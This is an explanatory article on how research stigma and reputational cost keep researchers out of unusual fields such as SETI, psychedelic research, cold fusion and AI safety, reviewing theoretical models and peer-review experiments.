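# Social stigma and reputational cost as barriers to entering unusual research fields

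## What research stigma is and how its effects can be studied

Research stigma is disrepute that spreads from a subject of study to the people who work on it. It has affected astronomers who listen for signals from other civilizations, psychiatrists who test LSD as a medicine, and chemists who study cold fusion. Researchers who expect colleagues to ridicule or avoid them may choose another subject. If enough of them do, the field stays small regardless of its merits.

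How much this fear deters people is an open question, and the answer affects how a field should recruit. For years, AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, sounded like science fiction to many computer scientists. If embarrassment kept capable people out, endorsements from eminent scientists and posts at well-known universities should bring them in. If they stayed away because nobody would pay them, or because they saw no problem they knew how to work on, endorsements will do little, and the effort should go into funding salaries or defining problems they can work on.

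### The basic terms

Many writers begin with the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963), which defined a stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and that makes its bearer a lesser person in other people's minds. His examples were mostly people with disabilities, criminal records or histories of mental illness, but the definition also applies to research because he held that the discredit depends on a stereotype as well as the attribute. He observed that people in some American jobs hide their lack of a degree, while people in others hide that they have one. Similarly, an interest in alien radio signals may seriously damage a junior astronomer's reputation but does not harm a novelist's.

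Definitions of stigma have multiplied, and *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications* notes that investigators often offer none. For research, the term is useful in a narrow sense, as a mark of discredit attached to a subject and passed on to those who work on it. For *Stigma in science*, Joffe, Rossetto and colleagues (2017) interviewed 17 earthquake scientists, one of whom said that some people immediately dismiss seismic work that contains the word "prediction".

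Reputational cost is the standing, and with it the jobs, grants or publications, that a researcher loses or expects to lose by choosing a subject. Another of the seismologists said that nobody wants earthquake prediction on a CV "because it just looks bad". Expected and actual losses can differ, since a student may fear a penalty that no hiring committee would impose. Goffman's distinction between the discredited, whose stigma others already know about, and the discreditable, who can still hide it, also applies to researchers. A researcher can usually leave a line off the CV or never write the proposal, and there is then no record that the stigma had an effect.

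Stigma by association is discredit that a person acquires through contact with a stigmatized subject or group, rather than through any fault in their own work. Goffman called it courtesy stigma and had in mind the spouse of a mental patient or the daughter of an ex-convict. He thought that it weakens as it spreads outward and gives people a reason to avoid or end such ties. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), researchers who look for technosignatures, meaning any detectable sign of technology beyond Earth, have repeatedly faced stigma themselves and so keep their distance from the study of UFOs.

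The philosopher Huw Price uses the term "reputation trap" for a subject that outsiders avoid for fear of being discredited and whose insiders are too discredited to be heard. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, developed the idea from cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place in metal at about room temperature. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, describe how the physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi presented new cold fusion results to the physics faculty in Rome in December 1993. The senior professors listened politely and left mainly sorry that a good scientist was still working on cold fusion. The trap would explain why sound evidence might go unheard, but it doesn't help in deciding whether the evidence is sound. Price's leading example in 2015 was a reactor that the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi claimed to have built. By the end of 2017, after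 a lawsuit and a demonstration in Stockholm, Price had lost most of his confidence in it.

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which many people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others reject it. It persists because people who think they are alone in a view do not reveal it, as *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* explains. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed specialists in natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, about their own opinions and what they thought their colleagues believed. They greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that sheer scale would solve most of the field's problems.

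To show pluralistic ignorance, researchers must measure both people's private views and the views they attribute to others, as *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, explains. Both measurements should also concern the same people. In *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life*, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) instead compared respondents' own beliefs with their guesses about their close circle. Of the 6,114 respondents, most of them graduates with a strong interest in science, 95% thought that extraterrestrial intelligence exists, but only 49% thought that their close circle believed it. Eldadi and colleagues infer a "cosmic closet" in which believers keep quiet. The results don't establish this, because another 38% chose "uncertain" or "don't know" for their circle, and the respondents may have guessed about right. Their friends are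 not all science enthusiasts, and the public surveys that Eldadi and colleagues cite put belief at 47% across 24 countries and at 65% in the United States.

### Four bad reputations

People mean different things when they call a field stigmatized. Sometimes they mean that outsiders find the subject silly. In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, this reflex to laugh at the subject is known as the "giggle factor." People who laugh don't have to give a reason, so the researcher has no argument to rebut.

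Other subjects seem morally or politically dangerous rather than funny. In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) argue that scientists often obstruct one another's work to protect people whom the findings might hurt, or to protect the researcher from the consequences. They cite a 1948 survey of clinical and abnormal psychologists in which 17% of the men and 25% of the women wanted Alfred Kinsey's research on sexuality censored. One psychologist complained that Kinsey's book was already corrupting the young, an objection that assumes readers take the research seriously.

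Research can have low prestige without being stigmatized. In many sciences, for example, colleagues approve of repeating other people's experiments and maintaining shared data but reward this work poorly. Other subjects, such as perpetual motion, are ones that most experts think the evidence has refuted. A physicist already has good reasons not to work on perpetual motion machines, and the scorn such work would attract adds little to them.

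Real research subjects combine these reputations. The seismologists who spoke to Joffe and colleagues mostly believed that earthquake prediction was impossible, that it did harm (by spreading panic and drawing attention away from stronger buildings) and that working on it would damage a career. A costly research effort in the 1970s had failed, and Joffe and colleagues think the stigma very likely grew out of a reasoned judgement that prediction was not feasible. About a third of the interviewees still would not rule it out. A young seismologist who avoids the subject could have any or all of these reasons, and may not know which one decided it.

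The four are worth keeping apart because they have different remedies. A famous supporter can make a silly-sounding subject respectable, but that doesn't address the concern that the research will hurt people. Only better evidence should persuade someone who thinks the claim is false.

### Five well-known fields

Much of the discussion of research stigma draws on a few famous fields. One is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which began around 1960 with radio telescopes and now covers all kinds of technosignatures. In 2026 it is a small, recognized part of astronomy, and its premise is respectable. In a survey of 521 astrobiologists that Eldadi and colleagues cite, 58% agreed that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere.

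Psychedelic research tests drugs such as LSD and psilocybin as treatments for depression, addiction and other conditions. It nearly stopped around 1970, as governments restricted the drugs, and slowly resumed in the 1990s. Leading medical schools now run trials.

In 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had observed cold fusion. Many of those who still pursue it prefer the name low-energy nuclear reactions (LENR), and they are still looking for one experiment that other laboratories can repeat on demand. Physicists also do less contentious work in related areas. *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* (Feldman, 2026) reports evidence that the surroundings matter when deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuses. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) describes a thriving programme on exotic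 atoms, though it will not solve the energy crisis.

Early climate scientists studied whether carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil would warm the planet. Very few people worked on this question before the 1950s, and thousands do now. Climate engineering, the study of ways to cool the planet deliberately, such as reflecting sunlight back into space, remains contested.

AI safety, which includes alignment, studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. In the early 2000s, a few people worked on it, mostly outside universities. In 2026, AI companies, universities and government institutes all employ AI safety researchers. Price recalls planning Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and others. He remarked to Rees that some of its intended subjects had a reputation for being "a bit flakey", and the founders decided to use Cambridge's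 name to offset that reputation.

All five cases are famous, which is a reason to be careful with them. Outsiders usually learn of a stigmatized field because it recovered or because it failed in public. A field that stigma stopped early would have left some rejected applications and a few unpublished manuscripts, and probably no historian would have written about it. Anyone who reasons from the famous cases will therefore tend to underrate how thoroughly stigma can suppress a field and overrate how often a stigmatized subject deserved better. Price grants the second point, acknowledging that history holds far more fringe proposals that came to nothing than ones that later work vindicated.

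### Why a small field proves little

If only thirty people in the world work on a strange question, stigma is one possible reason. There may also be no money, so that a student who respects the subject still can't earn a living from it. The law may forbid the experiments or require so many licences that a trial takes years to start. The problem may be too hard: most of the seismologists described the Earth's crust as complex or chaotic, and goodwill from colleagues would not make it easier to study. Or people may have looked and correctly concluded that there was nothing to find.

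These causes also reinforce one another. In 2021 ARPA-E, the US government's agency for early-stage energy research, described LENR as a "stalemate" in which researchers needed funding to produce convincing evidence, but funders wanted that evidence first. This explains fairly well why so few people work on LENR, without any reference to ridicule. Joffe and colleagues describe a similar loop that starts with stigma. Researchers lose grants because others disapprove of their field, they do poor work because they lack resources, and the poor work confirms the disapproval. Doubts about the field are then well founded, partly because of the stigma.

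Testimony from people inside a field is not conclusive either. Goffman noticed that people sometimes blame a stigma for failures that had other causes. A rejected applicant in an unusual field can easily blame stigma, and may well be right. Clark and colleagues describe the same difficulty with censorship, where nobody can rerun the review of a paper with the same methods but a different conclusion to see whether the decision changes.

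The question is how many more people would enter a field if its stigma disappeared but the money, the law, the difficulty of the problem and the state of the evidence stayed the same.

### What each kind of evidence can separate

Theory can establish that a mechanism is possible, but not whether it operated in any actual field or how strongly. For instance, theory can show that a mild fear of ridicule could empty a field if everyone waits for someone else to go first.

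Experiments come closest to the counterfactual, because the experimenter can change the subject of a proposal and hold the rest fixed. In one that Clark and colleagues describe, ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave ordinary reasons, such as small samples, but applied them inconsistently, which the rejection letters alone would not have shown. The method is weaker when many experts do not believe the phenomenon under study is real. A reviewer who marks down a cold fusion proposal may be reacting to the stigma or may expect the experiment to find nothing, and changing the subject changes both reactions. A reviewer's low mark also does not show how many students it would deter.

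Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask people directly about their fear of stigma, including people who never entered a field, if the sample extends beyond it. But respondents may not know their own reasons, or may prefer to give a flattering one. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* treats its survey answers as something between sincere belief and signalling, even though its questions were about technical controversies, which are easier to answer candidly than questions about one's own cowardice.

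Publication, grant and career records have dates, so an investigator can check whether more researchers entered a field after a law changed or a funder arrived. These records leave out proposals that nobody wrote, and often people who changed the label on their work. Goffman observed that representatives of stigmatized groups campaign for softer words, and scientists do this too. Price quotes a member of a NASA team that reported fusion inside a metal lattice: "What we did was not cold fusion." A search for "cold fusion" would miss that team's papers.

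Case histories show the order of events, which helps isolate the effect of one obstacle when it lifts well before the others, but often several lift together. For example, Google funded about 30 researchers to re-examine cold fusion, and in 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no sign of it. In 2020 the European Union began funding two projects on low-energy nuclear reactions (LENR), and its description of one mentioned Google's work. Messinger and colleagues, some of whom work in the field, are sure that Google's reputation reduced the reputational risk for others. It may have, but the Google teams had also published new methods and described the conditions that no one had yet managed to test. Funders therefore had a scientific reason to act as well as a social one, and the order of events cannot show how much each mattered.

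## Theory: how a field's reputation can keep researchers out

A researcher can think well of a strange subject and still have good reason to avoid it. Colleagues who have no time to read her work will judge her partly by her subject, and they may be right to. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have proposed several explanations of how a field's reputation could keep capable people out. None of these explanations requires anyone to be spiteful or stupid, but they differ on who should enter first and what would persuade others to follow.

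### What colleagues infer from a choice of subject

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the researchers in a discipline are careless, and that an odd field attracts 1% of the careful ones and 5% of the careless ones. Of 1,000 researchers, nine careful people and five careless people then enter the field, so about 36% of entrants are careless. By Bayes' rule, a hiring committee that knows only a candidate's field should think her more than three times as likely to be careless as the average researcher in the discipline, even though most people in her field are careful.

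Careful people can anticipate this. If half of the careful people who would have entered the field stay away, the chance that an entrant is careless rises to about 53%. Their absence worsens the reputation that kept them out, even though nobody's work has got worse.

A field can end up with a high share of careless researchers even if it didn't disproportionately attract them at first. Suppose that 1% of careful researchers and 1% of careless ones would enter, so that the choice of field reveals nothing about how careful someone is, but colleagues wrongly suspect that it does. If their suspicion cuts the entry rate among careful researchers to 0.2%, while careless ones don't notice or don't mind, the probability that an entrant is careless is again 36%, and colleagues who check will find their suspicion confirmed.

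Whether such a spiral empties the field of careful people depends on how sharply they react to careless entrants. Suppose the number of careful people who enter each year is proportional to the careful share of the previous year's entrants. If a scandal pushes the careless share from 36% to 53%, it falls to 43% the next year, 39% the year after, and eventually back to 36%. If the number of careful entrants instead varies with the square of the careful share, the field still recovers from a careless share of 53%, but above 64%, fewer careful people enter each year until only careless ones are left.

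The remedy is better information about the individual. If careless entrants obtain a credential one fifth as often as careful ones, the chance that someone who holds it is careless falls from 36% to 10%, the figure for the whole discipline. A credential that both groups obtain equally often doesn't change the estimate, however prestigious it is. A series of independently reproduced results would probably lower the estimate, but a certificate of attendance would not.

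A good record also protects researchers who have one before they enter. If colleagues think there is only a 1% chance that a researcher is careless, her move into the unusual field raises their estimate to about 5%. We should therefore expect the first entrants to be people with established records, people who don't depend on strangers' opinions, and careless people. A graduate student with no publications lacks this protection, because a committee can only treat her as a typical entrant. It would take experiments to find out whether real committees reason this way.

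### Why honest experts keep quiet

Experts also influence a field without entering it, when they advise a funder or review a paper. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked when an honest expert would misreport what she believes. In his model, the world is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and an adviser receives a signal that is right more often than not. She is either honest, and wants what the decision maker wants, or biased, and wants him to lean towards 1 whatever the state. He cannot tell which. She reports 0 or 1, and he acts, learns the true state, and revises his opinion of whether she is biased. They then repeat the process once with a new state.

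For an odd field, 1 could mean "this deserves serious attention", and the biased adviser could be an enthusiast who would say so whatever the evidence. Morris gives a similar example, in which a journal editor relies on a referee who may have an ideological or other bias in favour of the paper.

Morris solves the game backwards. In the last round, the adviser has no reputation to protect, so an honest adviser reports her signal and a biased one always reports 1. The more the decision maker trusts the adviser, the more weight he gives a report of 1, so an adviser benefits from having his trust at the end of the first round. In the first round, the biased adviser must report 1 more often than the honest one. Otherwise, reporting 1 would not lower her reputation, and she would always do it. A report of 1 therefore lowers the adviser's reputation and a report of 0 raises it, whichever state turns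 out to be true.

Morris's formulas give the size of the effect. For example, the decision maker might think an adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased, and her signal might be right three times in four. If both rounds matter equally to biased advisers, they always report 1 in this case. If the adviser reports 1 and is right, the decision maker's trust in her falls from 50% to 43%. If she reports 1 and is wrong, it falls to 20%. If she reports 0, it rises to 100%, even if she is wrong.

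With these numbers, full honesty is still possible if the present decision matters to the honest adviser at least about a twelfth as much as the next one. When it matters much less, honest advisers report 0 so often that a report of 1 is no longer believable, and biased advisers lose their reason to make one. The decision maker then learns nothing from either type of adviser.

The adviser in this model cares only about good decisions, including future ones, so she wants people to keep listening to her. Likewise, a physicist might keep quiet about a cold fusion result that looks sound to her so that people will listen to her on larger decisions about energy research.

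In the model, scientists close to retirement are more likely to speak up, because someone who expects to give no more advice is in the same position as the adviser in the last round. People whom the decision maker trusts almost completely are also more likely to speak up, since one unwelcome report can hardly damage them. An adviser whom almost nobody trusts has no similar freedom, because she still gains by appearing honest.

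Morris's result depends on the adviser's evidence being "soft", meaning that it rests on expert judgement and she cannot prove it to others. If she could later prove what she had observed, concern for her reputation would make her honest. This suggests that experiments outsiders can check would help an unusual field more than testimonials from eminent supporters. A funder could also reward advisers for accuracy, or collect their opinions anonymously so that their reports could not harm their reputations.

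The result also depends on listeners suspecting bias in only one direction. If they thought an adviser was equally likely to be biased either way, she could report honestly in the simplest version of the model. Suspicion is rarely this balanced in unusual fields, because editors worry more about referees who are too fond of a strange idea than about referees who are too quick to dismiss it.

In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) extended Morris's model and found that in some circumstances unbiased experts will even take the unpopular side deliberately to improve their reputations. A famous scientist's support for an odd field may therefore not reflect their real opinion of its merits.

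Morris's adviser can make any report without effort, whereas a researcher who enters a field commits years to it. Morris also considers an adviser who makes the decision herself. If she cared enough about her reputation, she could prove she was unbiased by choosing an action so far towards 0 that no biased person would copy it. The equivalent for a researcher is to stay well away from the odd field, so the years of commitment do not obviously remove the problem.

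### How much standing a person can spend

Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, described a person's status as a balance of "idiosyncrasy credit", the good impressions that let her depart from a group's expectations before the group penalizes her. Newcomers earn credit by conforming and by being good at what the group does. Odd behaviour uses it up, and the group stops seeing someone as a member when her balance reaches zero. Hollander also proposed that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same odd behaviour, much as a strong record protects the researcher in the example above.

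On this account, a researcher should build a conventional reputation first and rely on it later when entering an unusual field. This is sensible advice for an individual, but the field would have to wait years for each recruit. Credit also belongs to one person in one group. An astronomer's standing among astronomers does not automatically give her more freedom among biologists, and nothing in Hollander's theory implies that her students inherit it. An eminent scientist could therefore enter an odd field safely while it remained just as risky for junior researchers who wanted to join her.

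Hollander offered a theory but no new data. In 2001, Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman tested a different theory, called middle-status conformity. According to this theory, people at the top feel secure enough to deviate, people at the bottom have given up on advancement and gain nothing by conforming, and people in the middle have the most reason to follow convention. According to a summary from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2001), they studied how readily 516 Silicon Valley law firms took up family law, which lawyers consider less prestigious than corporate law, over the 50 years to 1996. They also studied the recommendations securities analysts made during 1996. Fewer than 5% of these advised investors to sell, because analysts feared losing access to the managers they relied on for information. In both markets, those at the top and bottom of the rankings were the most likely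 to break with convention.

In science, the middle would include postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors who hope for tenure. If the pattern carries over, an unusual field's first members will be a few secure professors and a larger number of outsiders with no academic career to lose. This mixture could hurt the field, because the outsiders are easy to dismiss and colleagues may judge later entrants by them. The remedy would be secure posts for people in the middle. But scientists differ from lawyers and stock analysts, and there is little evidence from universities. *Effects of structural position in the network of academic job placement*, a dissertation on sociology departments, notes that little research examines whether a department's prestige affects its behaviour.

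High status also offers only limited protection. Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman, in *Betrayal as Market Barrier*, studied leading corporate law firms in Boston. These firms often took on family law, a low-status specialty, but stayed out of another one, representing individuals in personal injury suits. Their corporate clients strongly disapproved of personal injury work because it meant serving the other side. Similarly, a famous scientist may be free to study something her colleagues find silly, but not something they think harms a cause they share with her.

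### Waiting for others to go first

A researcher's field usually harms her reputation less as more people join it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modelled decisions that depend on how many others have already made them. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she will. In his main example, a riot, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window unprompted, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join in, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

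If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator breaks a window but nobody joins in, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

In general, if F(x) is the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the proportion who have acted by time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter's point, as Macy and Evtushenko explain in *Threshold Models Revised*, was that the distribution of interest in a group matters as well as the average. He also tried thresholds on a bell curve with an average of 25, and found that about six people rioted when the standard deviation was just below 12.2, while nearly everyone did when it was slightly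 above 12.2.

The same model can describe researchers deciding whether to enter a field. Two disciplines could have almost the same opinion of a subject, yet one could end up with a single specialist and the other with a hundred. Luck matters too. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37% of them contain no instigator, and another 14% contain exactly one instigator and nobody willing to be second. Academic departments are also small groups, so a subject may take hold at one university and fail at another by chance alone.

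People with low thresholds should enter first, because they are very interested in the subject or have little to lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, and untenured researchers presumably have higher thresholds for entering odd fields. Recruiters should then try to fill the gap in the sequence of thresholds. In the stalled crowd, one more person willing to act unprompted would restart the riot, while lowering someone's threshold from 60 to 40 would have no effect. But thresholds are hard to measure before people act, so a funder would seldom know where the gap was.

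Personal ties can also affect whether someone joins. Granovetter describes a woman with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 people have acted. She knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of whom have joined. If she counts friends double, she sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. A cluster of researchers at one university might therefore recruit colleagues whom the same number of scattered researchers would not. But in Granovetter's simulations, adding friendships seldom got the stalled riot going, and the total rarely exceeded five or ten rioters. In the crowd where everyone had rioted without friendships, adding them usually stopped the riot at one person.

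There is a little evidence that the model can predict real behaviour. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tested it on the spread of family planning in Korean villages. The model predicted better than ordinary statistical methods, but only when Dozier could explain more than about half of the variation in the women's thresholds, and some of the variables he used would not have been available in advance.

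The model explains little when people would make the same choice whatever others did. A chemist who is sure that cold fusion is an error will not take it up just because others have. Research also differs from a riot in that newcomers compete for discoveries. Granovetter mentions a diner who avoids both empty and packed restaurants. Similarly, an ambitious researcher may want to enter a field before others have solved the good problems, which gives her a reason to go early that few rioters have.

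People in Granovetter's crowd can see who has acted, but not who would like to. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model around this hidden support to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977, for example, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In Kuran's model, people choose which side to back in public by weighing the rewards of backing a side, which grow with the number of its supporters, against the discomfort of saying what they don't believe. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population wants complete change and nobody says so. Yet if people came to expect that more than 15% would support the opposition openly, everyone would end up supporting it.

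In Kuran's account, a shift in private opinion can make a revolution possible but cannot start one. A change in the rewards for backing each side can do both. News that many people secretly agree can start a revolution only if one is already possible. In one of his examples, no change in expectations would last, however large.

If an odd field is in a similar position, better evidence might persuade many researchers without any of them entering it. Jobs in the field could then bring people in, and so could an anonymous survey that revealed private support. But a survey could also discourage people if it showed less support than they had expected. The specialists in natural-language processing made this kind of mistake when they overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale alone.

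### When the penalty is a useful filter

Researchers cannot read everything, and a field's reputation is a quick guide to what they can skip. In the example with invented numbers, a discipline that ignores the odd field loses 1% of its careful researchers and avoids 5% of its careless ones, which may be worthwhile. A subject can deserve to be what the physicist David Goodstein called a "pariah".

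Whether a reader should skip the odd field depends on what the field might find. In the example, 64% of the people in the odd field are careful, against about 90% of those outside it. If careless work is worth nothing, a reader gains by turning to the odd field once a careful result there is worth more than about 1.4 times a careful result elsewhere. Any subject with a fair chance of mattering a great deal easily meets that threshold. Work on perpetual motion is worth practically nothing, whatever the researcher's credentials. Doubts about the people in a field justify only a modest penalty, so a strong one has to rest mainly on doubts about the subject. The threshold rises if careless results mislead people as well as wasting their time. Weighing that harm against the harm of missing a true result is a problem of inductive risk.

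Morris's analysis also supports a penalty, within limits. When advisers know that their reports affect their reputations, biased ones exaggerate less, and decision makers learn whom to trust. He weighs these gains against the loss when honest advisers hide what they know. If honest advisers tell the truth despite the pressure, there are only gains. If the pressure makes every report uninformative, the gains disappear too, because decision makers cannot use the reports to tell which advisers to trust.

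A reputational penalty can also create the difference that seems to justify it. Suppose equal numbers of careful and careless researchers would have entered a field, but suspicion kept the careful ones away. The field's poor reputation is then accurate about its members but is not evidence about its subject. The absence of careful researchers is even weaker evidence when people have thresholds, meaning that they enter only after enough others have. If 900 careful researchers had each examined a subject and declined it, their absence would be strong evidence against it, but if most of them were waiting for someone else to enter, it might reflect only a few people's judgement.

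Researchers may avoid a field because they fear for their reputations or because they doubt its claims. One way to tell which is to look at people who have little to lose, such as retired scientists, tenured professors with secure funding, and anonymous referees. If they avoid the subject too, doubt is a more likely explanation than fear. The test is imperfect because some of these people, such as retired scientists, may not know the recent research.

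## Experiments on how researchers in odd fields are judged

Several teams have shown randomly chosen groups of people the same piece of research with one detail changed, then compared the groups' ratings. The details range from a scientist's private drug use to the treatment in a medical trial, and only some concern the choice of research topic.

### Scientists who admit to taking psychedelics

Forstmann and Sagioglou (2021), in *How psychedelic researchers' self-admitted substance use and their association with psychedelic culture*, ran three experiments on public attitudes, with 952 participants in total. According to Warren (2021), in *Drug researchers who admit to using psychedelics*, the 185 participants in the first experiment read about a fictitious professor who had found promising results with psilocybin. Half read that he had "extensive personal experience" with psychedelics, and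 half that he had none. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated his integrity 5.0 on average, and the second group rated it 5.6. Participants who had taken psychedelics themselves also gave him a lower rating if he had used them. His drug use did not significantly affect how participants rated his research.

Times Higher Education's *Is it still too dangerous for researchers to admit drug use?* (2021) describes a second, larger experiment that used a mock-up of a research paper. In one version, a note said that the lead author went to the Peruvian Amazon once a year to take psychedelics with a shaman. Participants who saw this note again thought less of his integrity, but not of his findings. They were also just as willing to have healthcare providers pay for psilocybin.

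In the third experiment, all participants read the same scientific programme for a fictitious conference on psychedelics, but the social events differed. One version had a shamanic drum circle and group meditation, and the other had a brewery tour and a five-kilometre run. *Self-admitted psychedelic use and association with psychedelic culture harm perceptions* (Dolan, 2021) also describes different pictures, with colourful light installations in one version and an ordinary university auditorium in the other. This time participants rated the research itself as worse when it came with the drum circle, but only if they had never taken psychedelics.

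These experiments measure how much certain things a researcher might do or put up with while studying psychedelics harm their reputation. They don't measure the harm from choosing that subject, because all the scientists in them studied psychedelics. Many of the things tested are avoidable. Most psychedelic researchers are already guarded about their own drug use, according to Times Higher Education, and organizers can hold conferences in ordinary meeting rooms.

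The lower integrity ratings may also have causes other than stigma. Forstmann and Sagioglou counted being unbiased as part of integrity, and a reader could reasonably suspect that someone who enjoys a drug is less impartial about it. The decision maker in Morris's model similarly discounts an adviser who may be an enthusiast. Readers may also have disapproved of the professor breaking the law. Forstmann told Dolan that the reason was still unknown. The conference result looks more like stigma by association, because scientists presenting at a conference rarely choose the evening entertainment.

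### The same trial with an unconventional treatment

Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow (2000) varied the treatment being studied and used experts as judges. As the journalist Geoff Watts explains, they wrote a short, methodologically sound report of a placebo-controlled trial that had never taken place. In one version the treatment was hydroxycitrate, an orthodox appetite suppressant, and in the other it was homeopathic sulphur. Garrow edited the *European Journal of Clinical Nutrition*, so the team could send the reports on the journal's notepaper to reviewers who believed they were real. They also invented an institute in Vienna for the authors.

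Reviewers rated the paper's importance on a scale from "trivial even if true" to "major contribution to knowledge in the field." The homeopathic version scored significantly lower, but the ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly on any of eight elements, including methods, discussion and reliability. Watts suggests that reviewers found nothing specific to criticize and relied on a gut dislike.

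They may instead have had reasonable doubts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound trial finds an effect 80% of the time if a treatment works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After one positive trial, a reader who had given the treatment a 50% chance of working should be 94% sure that it works, while a reader who had given it a 1% chance should be only 14% sure. Homeopaths often dilute a remedy until almost none of the original substance remains, so most nutrition experts would start much closer to 1%. In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter criticizing the study, Green asked whether the unconventional treatment had any rationale.

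But doubt doesn't explain the pattern of ratings very well. Sceptical reviewers should have rated the homeopathic paper as less reliable, and they didn't do so significantly. Those who took the words "even if true" literally would also have set their doubts aside when they rated importance. If homeopathic sulphur did suppress appetite, that would be a far bigger discovery than another appetite suppressant drug.

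Garrow was surprised that the penalty was so small. He thought that a good trial of an unconventional treatment had a good chance of being published in an orthodox journal, and that journals publish few such trials because few people do them. If he is right, reviewers' bias accounts for little of the shortage. Researchers could still stay away because they overestimate how harsh reviewers are.

Disbelief clearly played some part in a similar experiment, *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*. One hundred people with a background in psychology each read one of two virtually identical abstracts, which presented the findings as either neuroscience or parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers. Readers rated the findings as stronger, more valid and more reliable when they were presented as neuroscience. Those less sympathetic to paranormal and related ideas gave the parapsychology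 abstract lower ratings. Reviewers are also hard on unwelcome results in conventional subjects. In *Publication Prejudices*, 75 journal reviewers read manuscripts with identical procedures but different results, and were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views.

### Proposals that are merely new

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) redesigned a real grant competition at an American medical school to study how experts treat research that is unusual only because it is unfamiliar. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 proposals from a pool of 150 on endocrine disease, and hid the applicants' names. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact.

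Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature, using standard medical keywords assigned by a librarian. In the 689 evaluations with full information about the applicants, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty, while among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

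Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random, but they did not randomise how novel the proposals were. They controlled for the applicants' publications and the proposal's topic and length, but could not rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average. Observational evidence from journals also points to a weaker penalty for novelty, or none. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found no strong link between novelty and reviewers' recommendations, and in physics journals reviewers favoured papers that were both novel and conventional.

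Novelty is a poor proxy for stigma. A proposal that combines two respectable topics for the first time is novel but carries no stigma, while SETI has met with ridicule even though it is decades old.

The experiment's other main result, which does rest on random assignment, is that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about 1.1 points between the closest and the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of a proposal's flaws. This result is more useful for choosing who should review an odd field. If it holds for stigmatized fields, a funder that fills its panel with insiders may get stricter scores than it expects. In a newer field experiment, 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs for a NASA robotic arm competition. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), which reports the experiment, concludes that a mix of expertise helps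 in recognizing innovations.

### How much a famous name helps

Hollander's theory implies that an eminent scientist can get away with odd behaviour that would ruin a beginner. A first step towards testing this is to measure how much a famous name helps when the work stays the same. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two of the team. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute who had 42.

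The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither. In the cleanest comparison, the author's name appeared on the manuscript but not in the invitation, so it could not influence who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
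|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

These are very large effects for a name. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the subject was worth investigating, which is what researchers in an odd field would hope to gain from a famous recruit. Inoua's disadvantage was less robust. When the invitation itself named him, the reviewers who accepted were more lenient, and the difference from anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

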